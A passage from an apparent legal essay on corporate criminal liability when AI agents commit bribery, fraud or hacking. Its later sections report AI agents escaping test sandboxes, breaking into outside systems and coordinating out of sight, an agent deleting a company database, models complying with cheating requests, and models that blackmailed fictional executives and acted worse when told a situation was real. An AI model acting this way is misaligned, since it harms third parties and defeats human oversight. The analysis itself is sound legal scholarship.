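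The joint CPS and SFO guidance on prosecuting companies dates from August 2025, and Willkie expected the two bodies to update it for section 250. The existing version lists a "genuinely proactive and effective" compliance programme as a reason not to prosecute, so prosecutors can consider a company's procedures when deciding whether to charge, even though those procedures are no defence. In June 2026 the SFO's director, Graham McNulty, named companies' liability for their senior managers as an enforcement priority. But the lawyers at the Red Lion Chambers meeting did not expect a large number of cases, and thought each agency would stick to the kinds of crime it already handles.

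It is also unsettled whether prosecutors must convict the manager before they can convict the company. Baker McKenzie think they must at least prove, to the criminal standard, that the manager committed the offence. This follows from the statutory wording, under which the organisation "also" commits the manager's offence.

### Why an AI agent is not "an individual"

Because "person" in a British statute normally includes a company, drafters write "individual" when they mean a human being. An AI agent that runs a division does what the second half of the definition describes, but it is not a senior manager because it is not an individual.

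The senior manager test uses function only to decide which individuals are senior enough, so software doesn't qualify by doing a senior manager's work. The best argument for including software is probably that the test ignores titles, pay and employment status and aims to catch whoever really runs things, so it shouldn't matter whether the manager is human. But courts are reluctant to stretch the words of a criminal statute against a defendant.

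Nobody appears to have made this argument seriously. No court has interpreted the definition, and commentary on section 250 has concentrated on which people it covers. Parliament did address AI elsewhere in the same Act. Section 248 lets ministers change the Online Safety Act 2023 to deal with harm to "individuals" from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of "AI services" to commit certain offences. It treats AI as a service that somebody provides and somebody else uses, not as a possible offender. This is only modest evidence about section 250, because section 248 amends a different statute.

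Redefining "senior manager" to include software would not be enough, because the senior manager has to commit an offence and an AI agent cannot commit one. Parliament would also have to define what it means for software to commit an offence such as bribery.

### Three versions of the supply contract

In the basic version of the running case, the AI agent pays the customer's employee and nobody at the firm knows. Section 250 makes no difference here, because it adds to the people whose guilt counts as the firm's, and none of those people is guilty.

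Now suppose that the agent sends the payment to the firm's sales director for approval, and the director approves it, knowing what it is for. The director runs all of the firm's sales but does not sit on the board. If approving the payment makes the director guilty of bribery, the firm is very probably guilty too:

1. Sales are a substantial part of the firm's activities, and the director manages them.
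2. Approving payments connected with winning contracts is the type of act that a sales director is there to do.
3. The director has committed an offence, so the firm also commits it.

The board's ignorance and its ban on bribery would not help the firm. At common law the firm would very probably have been innocent, so in this version the reform changes the result. It makes no difference that an AI agent proposed the payment, since a junior salesperson could have done the same.

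A lower-ranking approver would make the case less certain. A manager responsible for one of several sales regions might or might not manage a "substantial part" of a 400-person firm's business. A payment above the approver's spending limit could also lead to a dispute about authority. Apparent authority normally depends on how things look to an outsider, but the customer's employee dealt only with the software and may never have heard of the manager. The prosecutor would do better to rely on the Home Office's other formulation and argue that people in that position ordinarily approve such payments.

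In the third and hardest version, the agent runs a whole division. The division's nominal human head receives a weekly report but has not changed any of the agent's decisions for a year. It is unclear whether someone who no longer decides anything can still "play a significant role".

There is a good case that the head is no longer a senior manager. The definition is about what a person does, and Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) says it depends on "actual decision-making influence". On that reading, a senior title is not enough for someone to remain a senior manager. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) adds that a person's status "may also vary from time to time". The head could therefore have been a senior manager when the company introduced the agent but not a year later, even if the organisation chart stayed the same.

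On the other hand, the head may still be able to overrule the agent, change its targets or switch it off. The Home Office counts people in compliance roles among senior managers, and they mostly oversee other people's work, so a supervisor can have a significant role without making the daily decisions. The first half of the definition also covers decisions about how activities are to be managed. Leaving software to run a division is such a decision, and arguably the head makes it again every week by letting the arrangement continue. The head is probably still a senior manager if they read the reports and can step in, but probably not if they could do nothing without going to the board.

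Whoever writes the agent's instructions and sets its spending limits may have taken the place of the division's head, because that person is in effect organising the division's work. It could be an engineer whom nobody at the firm thinks of as management, or even an outside contractor, since employment status is irrelevant.

A company must have at least one human director, and directors will normally be senior managers, but that status alone does not make them guilty of an offence. If the head saw the agent's prediction about the payment in a weekly report and let the payment go ahead, the head may be guilty, and the decision is also good evidence that the head's role was significant. Both guilt and a significant role are much harder to prove if the head never opened the reports. If a human divisional director had made the same payment for the same reason, the firm would almost certainly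 be guilty under section 250. When an agent makes the payment, the prosecutor has to find a guilty person among the people around it, who may have known very little.

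## What the humans behind an agent must have known or intended

What a person behind the agent must have known or intended depends on the offence. Bribery requires intention or, in one form, knowledge or belief. Fraud requires dishonesty. Misleading investors requires only recklessness, which is easier to prove. Someone who should have known what the agent was doing but did not is negligent, and negligence is not enough for any of these crimes. To attribute one of these crimes to the company, a prosecutor must still prove that a sufficiently senior person had the required state of mind.

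### Intention, and the agent as an instrument

A person intends a result if they act in order to bring it about. Under *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, a jury may also find intention if the result was virtually certain to follow and the defendant realised this. Foreseeing that a result might well happen can be evidence of intention, but is not itself intention.

If a human intends the crime, using software to commit it makes little difference to liability. Suppose the sales director in the running case tells the agent to pay the customer's employee in return for the contract. The director is guilty of bribery even though the agent made the transfer. The simplest explanation is that the agent is a tool and the director made the payment through it, much as a person pays rent by standing order.

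Another explanation is innocent agency, the doctrine that someone who commits a crime through an innocent human is guilty as if they had done the act personally. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* illustrates it with *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century case in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She passed part of it to their child, who died. He was guilty of murdering the child, but she was not. In *Cogan and Leak* (1976), a husband led a friend to believe his wife consented to sex when he knew she did not. The friend escaped conviction because of this mistake, but the husband was guilty. A user who gets an AI agent to hack a real company by telling it the target is a simulation is in much the same position as that husband.

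Software fits awkwardly into innocent agency, because the innocent agent in these cases was a person. This probably doesn't matter much, since something that isn't a person is even easier to call a tool.

But neither explanation helps the prosecutor when no human wanted the crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme and hired people online to do the physical work. The paper concludes that neither the user nor the developer had the necessary intent, and that the people hired are liable only if they knew what they were part of. The basic version of the running case has the same result, because the firm told its agent to win contracts and nobody there foresaw a bribe as virtually certain.

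The harder case is when a user wants one crime and the agent commits a worse one. The paper suggests that the user is responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. That was roughly the law on accomplices until 2016, when the Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* that foresight is only evidence of intention. So if a manager tells the agent to bribe a buyer with football tickets, and the agent also pays £50,000 in cash, the manager is not guilty of the second bribe just because they foresaw it as possible. To convict, the jury would have to conclude that the manager intended the agent to pay the cash if the tickets failed.

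### Knowledge, and deciding not to know

Under the second form of the offence in the Bribery Act, a person commits bribery by giving someone an advantage while *knowing or believing* that it would be improper for them to accept it. Suppose the customer requires impartiality in its buyers' contracts and forbids them to take money from suppliers. A manager who knows this and approves the fee is probably guilty, and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the manager hoped the fee would achieve.

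The manager who saw the fee in a weekly report and decided not to ask about it is a harder case. English courts treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. In *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986), the House of Lords said a court can find knowledge if the defendant avoided asking questions because they suspected the truth and did not want it confirmed. In *Manifest Shipping v Uni-Polaris* (2001), a marine insurance case, the Lords added that the suspicion must be well grounded and directed at specific facts.

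The suspicious manager, who noticed that the payee worked for the customer, meets this description. A manager who has only a vague idea that AI agents misbehave does not, and nor does one who was too busy to open the report. If the manager asked the engineers to remove payees' names from future reports, that would be wilful blindness if the aim was to avoid seeing another name like this one, but carelessness if it was to make the reports shorter.

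A weekly report usually lists payments the agent has already made, and learning about a payment afterwards does not make a manager guilty of making it. If the fee is due in monthly instalments, the manager's silence before the next one might count, but English law rarely punishes people for failing to act. One exception is for someone who has the right to control an offender and deliberately lets the offence happen. In *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), the owner of a speeding car was guilty of aiding the offence, whoever was driving, because he was in the car and could have stopped it. But a person cannot aid an offence that nobody commits, and an AI agent does not commit offences. The prosecutor would have to argue that the manager made the payment by keeping the agent running with the power to pay. That argument is plausible for a manager who renews the agent's budget each month and much less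 so for one who only receives the reports.

The manager might be guilty of a different offence, false accounting. Under section 17 of the Theft Act 1968, a person commits it by dishonestly using, with a view to gain, an account they know "is or may be" misleading. The agent recorded the payment as a consultancy fee. If the manager learned the truth and then gave auditors figures containing that label, the manager's own conduct could be the crime, regardless of what anyone knew at the time of the payment.

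### Recklessness, and messages that nobody checked

In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop. The fire spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The boys had not realised this could happen, and the House of Lords quashed their convictions. It held that a person is reckless only if they are aware of a risk and taking it is unreasonable in the circumstances known to them. A person who is unaware of the risk is not reckless, even if it would have been obvious to everyone else.

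The Law Commission uses this test in its example of an AI system that lies to investors. A person commits an offence under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 if they make a false or misleading statement intending to induce someone to enter into certain investment agreements, or being reckless as to whether it may induce them. They must also know that the statement is false or misleading, or be reckless about whether it is. In the example, a company lets an autonomous system write and send all its communications with investors, and no employee reads them. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign if it makes false statements about the company's products, so it makes them.

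The inducement element is easy to prove, because the messages are presumably meant to attract investment. It would be harder to prove that anyone knew the statements were false, since nobody read the messages. The Law Commission thinks recklessness may also be hard to establish. The company knew that the system was making statements but did not know about any particular one. It might not have foreseen the risk that some would be false, or might reasonably have thought that risk very small.

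The first of these points is a stronger argument against finding knowledge than against finding recklessness. A manager who orders 10,000 letters sent unread, expecting some to contain false claims, is aware of the risk that any one of them does, but doesn't know which ones do. Few managers who have used a language model could credibly deny knowing that it sometimes gets facts wrong.

A better defence is that taking the risk was not unreasonable. Suppose the manager in charge of investor relations had the system tested on 5,000 messages and found three small mistakes. The manager knowingly risked occasional random errors, some of which would make the company look worse, but the system turned out to lie because lying worked. Section 89 does not require the manager to have foreseen *why* a statement would be false, so awareness of the risk of random errors may satisfy the first half of the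 test. But a jury has to judge reasonableness on the circumstances as the manager knew them, and the manager did not know that the system had any tendency to lie. An acquittal seems likely unless there were warning signs, such as complaints from investors or an unexplained jump in sales.

### Dishonesty, and the finance director who approved a draft

The result is very different if a human approves the statement. The law firm WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) describes a listed company that uses AI to draft an announcement before its half-year results. The draft states that a big project has become a profitable contract. The finance director knows the contract is still under negotiation, though very likely to go ahead. The director approves the announcement anyway, hoping to raise the share price, and assumes the company can blame the software if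 anyone complains. The negotiations then collapse.

The likely charge is fraud by false representation, under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006. It requires a person to dishonestly make a representation that is untrue or misleading, knowing that it is *or might be* so, and intending to cause a gain or a loss.

The test for dishonesty comes from *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). A professional gambler won about £7.7 million from a London casino by exploiting tiny differences in the patterns on the card backs, and sincerely believed that this was not cheating. The Supreme Court held that a court must first find out what the person actually knew or believed about the facts, and then ask whether their conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. The person's own opinion about what counts as honest does not matter.

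The finance director knew that there was no contract and approved a statement that there was one. It is no defence that the software wrote the statement, and as WilmerHale point out, it became the company's own when the company released it. The director's plan to blame the software strengthens the case against the director, since people who think they are being honest don't usually prepare an excuse. The company would be guilty too, because the director is plainly a senior manager.

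A harder case is a director who knows nothing about the project and approves the draft announcement without checking it. WilmerHale suggest that such a person may "know" that the statement might be untrue if they understood the limits of AI, appreciated a real risk that the statement was misleading and chose not to verify it. Records of the company's AI training could help to prove that the director understood those limits. But the appreciation of a real risk has to be the most important condition, because everyone who uses an AI system knows, in a weak sense, that any sentence it writes might be wrong. If that were enough, only the requirement of dishonesty would protect a busy executive from liability for fraud. Ordinary decent people would probably call the executive careless rather than dishonest, unless there was some reason to doubt this announcement in particular.

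As the comparison with the investor messages shows, a human who approves each statement may be guilty of fraud, and the company may be guilty through that person. When nobody reads the statements, it is hard to find a guilty person at all. In *Tesco*, having a human supervisor helped the company defend itself, but for offences that require knowledge or dishonesty, a reviewer makes the company easier to convict. Removing reviewers for this reason could backfire, because a memo explaining the decision would be strong evidence that its author knew of the risk.

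### Vague goals and the proof of intent

Prosecutors rarely have a confession, so they usually prove intention from what a person said and did. A manager who wants a bribe paid normally has to say something about it to a human employee, but may only need to give an AI agent an ambitious target.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine can do it for them without explicit orders. Participants saw ten die rolls and had to report the results. They earned one US cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, so they could make money by lying. The first study randomly assigned 597 people to four groups:

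- The first group reported the rolls themselves. About 95% were honest.
- The second gave a machine explicit rules, by choosing what it should report for each possible roll. About 75% chose honest rules.
- The third trained a machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were accurate, somewhat inflated or all sixes. About 50% chose the accurate set.
- The fourth set a goal for the machine, on a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Only about 15% chose full accuracy.

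In a second study, with 801 participants, people in the machine groups could report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated to the machine, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

The researchers' explanation is that people find explicit cheating uncomfortable because they do not like to see themselves as dishonest, and a vague instruction reduces that discomfort. This seems to be a problem for prosecutors, since the instructions that made cheating easiest are also the weakest evidence of what the person wanted.

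The stakes in these experiments were a few cents and the only victim was the researchers' budget, so we can't conclude that 85% of managers would use vague targets to get their agents to commit crimes. Firms also mostly instruct AI agents in words, and the results for written instructions were weaker. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents, and by their own account about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating. There was no good evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. A fourth study, on tax evasion, did find a small difference. On average, people intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%.

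The bigger difference was in how the agents responded. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models complied with about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. These models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well out of date, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. The legal point depends less on those rates. A human employee who receives a corrupt order may refuse, report it or later give evidence about it, so the prosecutor loses a potential witness when the order goes to an AI agent that simply complies.

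Intent is also easier to prove from a vague goal in the die-roll task than in a real company. Participants had no honest way to earn more from a given set of rolls, so someone who turned the dial to "maximize profit" could hardly have wanted anything but false reports. A firm can win a supply contract honestly, by offering a lower price or a better product, so a manager who tells an agent to win it has given almost no evidence of wanting a bribe.

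The surrounding facts can weaken that protection. A jury might infer intention if the manager knew that no honest bid could succeed, deleted a standing instruction not to pay customers' staff, or replied "find a way" when the agent reported that it had exhausted its lawful options. Such exchanges are normally in writing, unlike a conversation in a corridor. WilmerHale expect investigators to ask for prompts, and Köbis and colleagues accept that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to humans.

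### The incidents of 2026

By the end of 2026 it was public knowledge that AI agents sometimes break into computers without anyone asking them to. This public knowledge might make recklessness easier to prove.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal in June and accessed public and non-public files. The prime minister said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The Australian lawyer Avinash Singh said that the country has no criminal offence for harm that AI causes "without human intent or negligence" (Taylor, *Humans or robots?*, 2026).

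*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of the evaluation organisation METR and a contractor, found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the July break-in at Hugging Face over several days on a message board that nobody had approved. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

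If this had happened in England, the obvious charge would be unauthorised access under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The defendant must intend to gain access to a program or data, and must know that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so someone who sends an agent to hack whatever it can find is guilty. But a researcher who wanted the agents to stay inside a test environment did not intend to gain access to anything outside it. Under section 3, recklessness about damaging a computer's operation is enough, but the defendant must still know that what they did was unauthorised. Proof that a researcher recklessly let an agent escape would therefore not be enough for a conviction under either section.

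American law has a similar problem. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) says that hacking law "assumes a human intended the break-in". Nobody had brought criminal charges over the OpenAI incidents by 13 October 2026, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

Civil claims have gone further. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes access to it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit also relies on a new section of California's Civil Code, which prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI says the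 suit is "completely without merit". The new section's effect seems limited. It removes one defense, but the computer crime law still requires proof that someone at OpenAI acted knowingly.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during testing and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. The case is civil and based on public nuisance and unfair competition. The state seeks court orders and the profits from the allegedly risky practices. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports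 that the state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation.

A court can call a risk foreseeable if a sensible person in OpenAI's position would have anticipated it, but to prove recklessness under *R v G*, a prosecutor would have to identify someone who actually did. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them may not matter in a civil claim, but it could decide an English criminal case, because someone who ignored a sign was aware of it, while someone who missed it was at most negligent.

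OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint about fairness is reasonable. A prosecutor in a later case could still quote it as evidence that the industry knew of the problem, though it is not evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew in July.

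### General awareness and the particular risk

Four incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models illustrate the difference between knowing that agents misbehave and being aware of a particular risk. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. They also ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

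Anthropic had some general awareness that its models could behave harmfully. *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the company's incidents partly to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that the company had described both in earlier publications about its models. Its staff therefore could not easily claim surprise that a model would attack a target it should have left alone. But if they believed that the model was offline, they were not aware of a risk to any real company. Even a careless belief would be a defence to a charge based on recklessness, provided that they really held it and had not recognised that it might be wrong.

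The defence gets weaker with each incident. After Anthropic disclosed the first three cases on 30 July, anyone there who ran a similar test without checking the internet connection would have struggled to deny knowing about this risk. In the UK AI Security Institute's own incident, which Anthropic mentions, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so they could not say they thought it was offline. A court would instead have to ask what they expected the model to do with that access, and whether the value of the test justified the risk.

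Under *R v G*, the person must have been aware of a risk that matters to the offence charged. For section 89, that is the risk of a false statement. People have known for years that language models produce false statements, so the break-ins add little. For an offence of recklessly causing damage, it is the risk of that kind of damage, and a manager who has read about what happened at Hugging Face knows more about that risk than one who has not. But knowing that an experimental model hacked a website during a security test falls well short of knowing that a purchasing agent with its safeguards in place might do the same.

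The Law Commission, discussing negligence, says that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". The worry is that every harm from an autonomous system might count as foreseeable. The same worry applies to recklessness, because if a general belief that agents do strange things were enough, every manager who deployed one would count as aware of every risk. Recklessness would then depend only on whether the risk was reasonable to take. Courts should require awareness of a more specific risk, shown for example by a developer's warning about the model in that type of work, or by an earlier incident at the same firm.

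In the running case, none of this leads to a conviction for bribery, because recklessness is not enough for that offence. Suppose that the sales director had read that agents form illegal cartels in simulated markets, thought that this one might bribe someone, and deployed it anyway. The director would have been reckless in the ordinary sense, but would not have intended a bribe, or known or believed that anyone was going to receive one. If a suspicious payment later appears on the director's screen, publicity about misbehaving agents can help to prove wilful blindness by making an innocent explanation harder to believe, but the director must still have suspected that particular payment.

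This gives firms a reason not to examine their agents' conduct closely. Anthropic found its fourth case only by going back through transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. What its staff learned from the search makes them easier to accuse of recklessness if the same thing happens again. If a firm keeps its agents' logs but never reads them, its managers don't gain that knowledge, and they are safe from a charge of wilful blindness unless they avoid confirming a specific suspicion.

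## Whether an AI agent's own state of mind can count as the company's

In the basic version of the running case, the closest thing to an intention to bribe is the prediction in the agent's logs that the "consultancy fee" would secure the contract. A court could convict the firm by treating this as the firm's intention, much as American courts treat an employee's intention as the employer's. The law would first have to accept that software can intend something, and then attribute that intention to the firm.

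### Respondeat superior and the missing employee

*Respondeat superior* ("let the master answer") began as a civil rule that made employers pay for harm their staff caused. The US Supreme Court extended it to crime in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v United States* (1909). The railroad's managers had broken a federal statute by giving a sugar company secret rebates on the published freight rates. The railroad objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court upheld the conviction and rejected the old doctrine that a corporation could not commit a crime.

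Under the modern federal rule, a prosecutor has to prove three things:

1. An employee or agent committed the crime, with whatever state of mind it requires.
2. That person was acting within the scope of the job.
3. That person meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. It does not matter whether the company actually profited.

A company cannot defend itself by showing that the employee disobeyed instructions. In *United States v Hilton Hotels*, the company was found guilty after a purchasing agent threatened a supplier with the loss of the hotel's business, even though the hotel's managers had told him not to.

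An AI agent that wins contracts by bribery would not meet the first condition, because software cannot commit a crime, but it would easily meet the second and third. Making payments is part of its job, and its whole goal is to benefit the company. *Operational Agency* suggests that when a company's employees build a goal such as maximising revenue into a system, that goal is directly analogous to an employee acting for the company's benefit.

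### What it could mean for software to intend a result

The criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy proposed filling this gap with a model of "direct liability", in which the AI system itself does the prohibited act and has the guilty state of mind. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) summarises the model. The act is relatively simple to establish, since a self-driving car that breaks the speed limit has clearly done something, but the state of mind is much harder. The model also raises odd questions, such as whether a malfunctioning program could plead something like insanity.

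Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, worked on the harder part, and built definitions of intent out of existing criminal law, mostly from the UK. The definitions do not require consciousness. They do require a system that chooses between actions, prefers some outcomes to others and can predict what its actions will cause. Such a system *directly intends* a result if four conditions hold when it acts:

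1. Free agency: it could have done something else.
2. Knowledge: it is able to observe or infer the result.
3. Foreseeable causality: by its own estimate, the action can cause the result. The result doesn't have to be likely, because an assassin who tries a very long shot still intends to kill.
4. Aim: either it aims at the result ("explicit aim"), or it had an alternative that, by its own estimate, was less likely to cause the result ("implicit aim").

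Ashton separately defines intent for results that the system did not want for their own sake. *Means-end intent* covers a result that is a necessary step towards something the system directly intends. *Oblique intent* covers side effects that the system considers almost certain to follow from its action, or almost certain to follow if its plan succeeds. Ashton's example is a person who plants an unreliable bomb on an airliner to claim the insurance. The passengers' deaths are not almost certain when the person plants the bomb, but are almost certain if it explodes, so the person obliquely intends them.

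Means-end intent fits the running case best:

1. The firm told the agent to win the contract, so winning it is the agent's explicit aim.
2. The agent made the payment as part of its plan to win.
3. On that plan, the payment would work by leading the customer's employee to favour the firm.
4. The agent therefore intended the employee to favour the firm, as a means to the contract.

Ashton cites *R v Smith* (1960), an English bribery case with the same logic. The defendant offered a mayor a bribe to expose corruption. The court held that he intended to corrupt the mayor, whatever his ultimate purpose.

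A defence lawyer would attack the third step. The logs contain a prediction that the payment would secure the award, but perhaps no explanation of why. If the agent expected the consultant to give advice on writing a better bid, the same payment and prediction would involve no intent to bribe.

Implicit aim would avoid this difficulty, but it is far too broad. Suppose a delivery agent sends out a van, estimating a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash. Leaving the van in the depot would have been less likely to kill anyone, so by this definition the agent directly intends a death. Ashton defends the condition by saying that courts already reason this way, for example when they infer that someone who fires a loaded gun at a person's head means to harm them. But courts treat the choice of action as *evidence* of a purpose, which a jury can reject, whereas under Ashton's condition the choice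 is enough even if there was no such purpose. A court that adopted these definitions would do better to leave out implicit aim.

Even then, Ashton's definitions would cover only some offences. Fraud also requires dishonesty, which Ashton does not define. For offences that require knowledge, Ashton mentions a suggestion by the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch that an AI system knows a fact if it treats it as practically certain.

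### How a prosecutor would prove it

The trial judge in *R v Moloney*, a murder case, told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended. Ashton thinks courts could do better with algorithms, because experts can look inside them. This is true of a program that scores each option and stores the scores, but less so of the models behind most AI agents. The Law Commission says that even their developers may be unable to identify the reasons for an output, and that a model's own explanation of its output is not necessarily reliable.

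The best evidence is probably what the agent wrote before it acted. The prediction in the running case is useful because the agent recorded it before making the payment, when no one was asking it to justify anything. But an agent may write down thousands of predictions and act on very few. The prosecutor would want to connect this prediction to the decision, perhaps by showing that the agent compared the fee with a price cut and chose the fee because it was more likely to succeed.

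An agent's explanations after the event are much weaker evidence. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted a storage volume containing the company's main database in about nine seconds. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that the agent then produced a written confession listing the principles it had violated. Such a confession would be powerful evidence if a human employee had written it. Coming from a language model, it mainly shows that the model could identify which rules its actions had broken, and it is poor evidence of what led to the deletion.

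A prosecutor could also rerun the agent under changed conditions, which is impossible with a human suspect. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, as Ashton describes it, a system intends an outcome, roughly, if it would have acted differently had that outcome been unobtainable. In the running case, an expert could recreate the bid 200 times as it was, and 200 times with the payee moved to a job with no say over the contract. If the agent often pays in the original version and almost never in the altered one, the payment was very likely for influence and not for advice.

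A rerun of the negotiation would be good evidence if the expert could get it, but the developer may have withdrawn that version of the model, and the customer's side is hard to recreate. Models also do not always behave in tests as they do in real use. The Law Commission describes an experiment in which a developer put 16 models in charge of email in a simulated business. Some of them blackmailed fictional executives, and some behaved worse when told that the situation was real. So a rerun in which the agent behaves well would not prove much. Even a clear result would show only how the agent tends to behave, and the jury has to be sure about one payment.

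### The programmer's state of mind

Another option is to ask what the software's programmer was thinking and ignore the software's apparent intent. The Singapore Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract case. B2C2 used an algorithm to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2's programmer had given the algorithm a "deep price" to quote if it had no market data. An error in Quoine's software then emptied the market, and Quoine's system closed out some other customers' positions by trading with B2C2 at about 250 times the normal rate. Quoine cancelled the trades. It argued that the contracts were void, because in common law a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a term and the other party knows it.

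No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. Ashton explains that because the algorithms were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, the court looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. It asked whether the programmer knew that anyone who accepted the deep price would be doing so by mistake, and had designed the program to take advantage of this. Quoine lost because it could not prove this.

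Lord Mance dissented. He thought the law should adapt to algorithms to reach "the results that reason and justice would lead one to expect". He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He considered it obvious that such a trader would have seen that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach is sensible for a program like B2C2's, because a person chose the deep price and had reasons for it. But nobody wrote a rule telling the agent in the running case to pay customers' staff. The developer trained the model on an enormous amount of data and had never heard of this customer, and the firm only supplied a goal and a budget. Unless someone had planned the crime, none of these people would have thought about the payment when they did their work, so a court applying this approach would always acquit the firm.

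Ashton cites a commentator, Yeo, who reads the decision as limited to deterministic programs. But determinism seems to be the wrong test, because an engineer can set up a language model to always give the same output for the same input, and still no human would have chosen that output.

English private law does not give criminal courts a ready-made answer. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms covers only non-deliberate harms, so it is of little help in attributing intent. The civil claim closest to fraud is deceit, which requires the claimant to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false and intended the claimant to act on it. Ashton warns that if criminal law refuses to develop a theory of intent for algorithms, private and regulatory law may each develop their own.

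### Objective standards

Lord Mance's question is one of many legal tests that depend on how a reasonable person would have behaved or understood something, not on what anyone privately meant. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues for applying these tests to AI. One of Rane's examples is the 1907 American case *Embry v Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods*. An employee threatened to quit unless the company renewed his contract, and its president told him to "go ahead, you're all right". The president later said he had not meant to renew it. The court held the company to the contract because a reasonable person would have understood his words as a promise. More recently, a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for false information its chatbot had given a customer, without needing to decide whether the chatbot intended anything.

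The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI systems do not have intentions as humans do, and that a law which depends on intention might therefore give immunity to anyone who uses AI. They propose applying objective standards instead. The law could either presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or drop intention and require reasonable care.

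English law once applied the presumption to humans. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), the House of Lords held that a person intends the natural consequences of an action if a reasonable person would have foreseen them. Ashton notes that this rule did not last long, because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Parliament reversed it in 1967. Reviving it for companies that use AI agents would have the same fault, because a firm that had merely failed to foresee a bribe would be convicted of intending one.

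A duty of reasonable care describes the firm's wrong more accurately. The firm would be guilty of supervising its agent badly, and the court would not have to pretend that anyone wanted a bribe. But this would be a different offence from bribery, probably with a lower sentence, and Parliament would have to create it.

### Operational agency

*Operational Agency* tries to use evidence about the software without giving the software a mind. It proposes that courts examine three features of an AI system, and treat each as evidence about the humans responsible for it:

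- What the system is designed to pursue, as a proxy for intent. A system that rewards getting round copyright protections is evidence that its developer intended infringement, whereas an instruction to "maximize user engagement at all costs" suggests recklessness or negligence.
- What the system can predict, as a proxy for foresight. If its logs contain a warning about some harm, its developer cannot claim that the harm was unforeseeable.
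- What safeguards it has, as evidence of whether its makers took reasonable care.

The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, and use these features to decide how much each person or company contributed to the harm. Because this is not strict liability, nobody is at fault if no reasonable developer could have predicted the behaviour and the safeguards were sound.

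The method works well when people chose the system for what it was built to do. The paper applies it to the litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The US government alleges that the landlords supplied confidential data and that RealPage designed the software to replace "competition with coordination". If so, the software's purpose is good evidence of RealPage's purpose.

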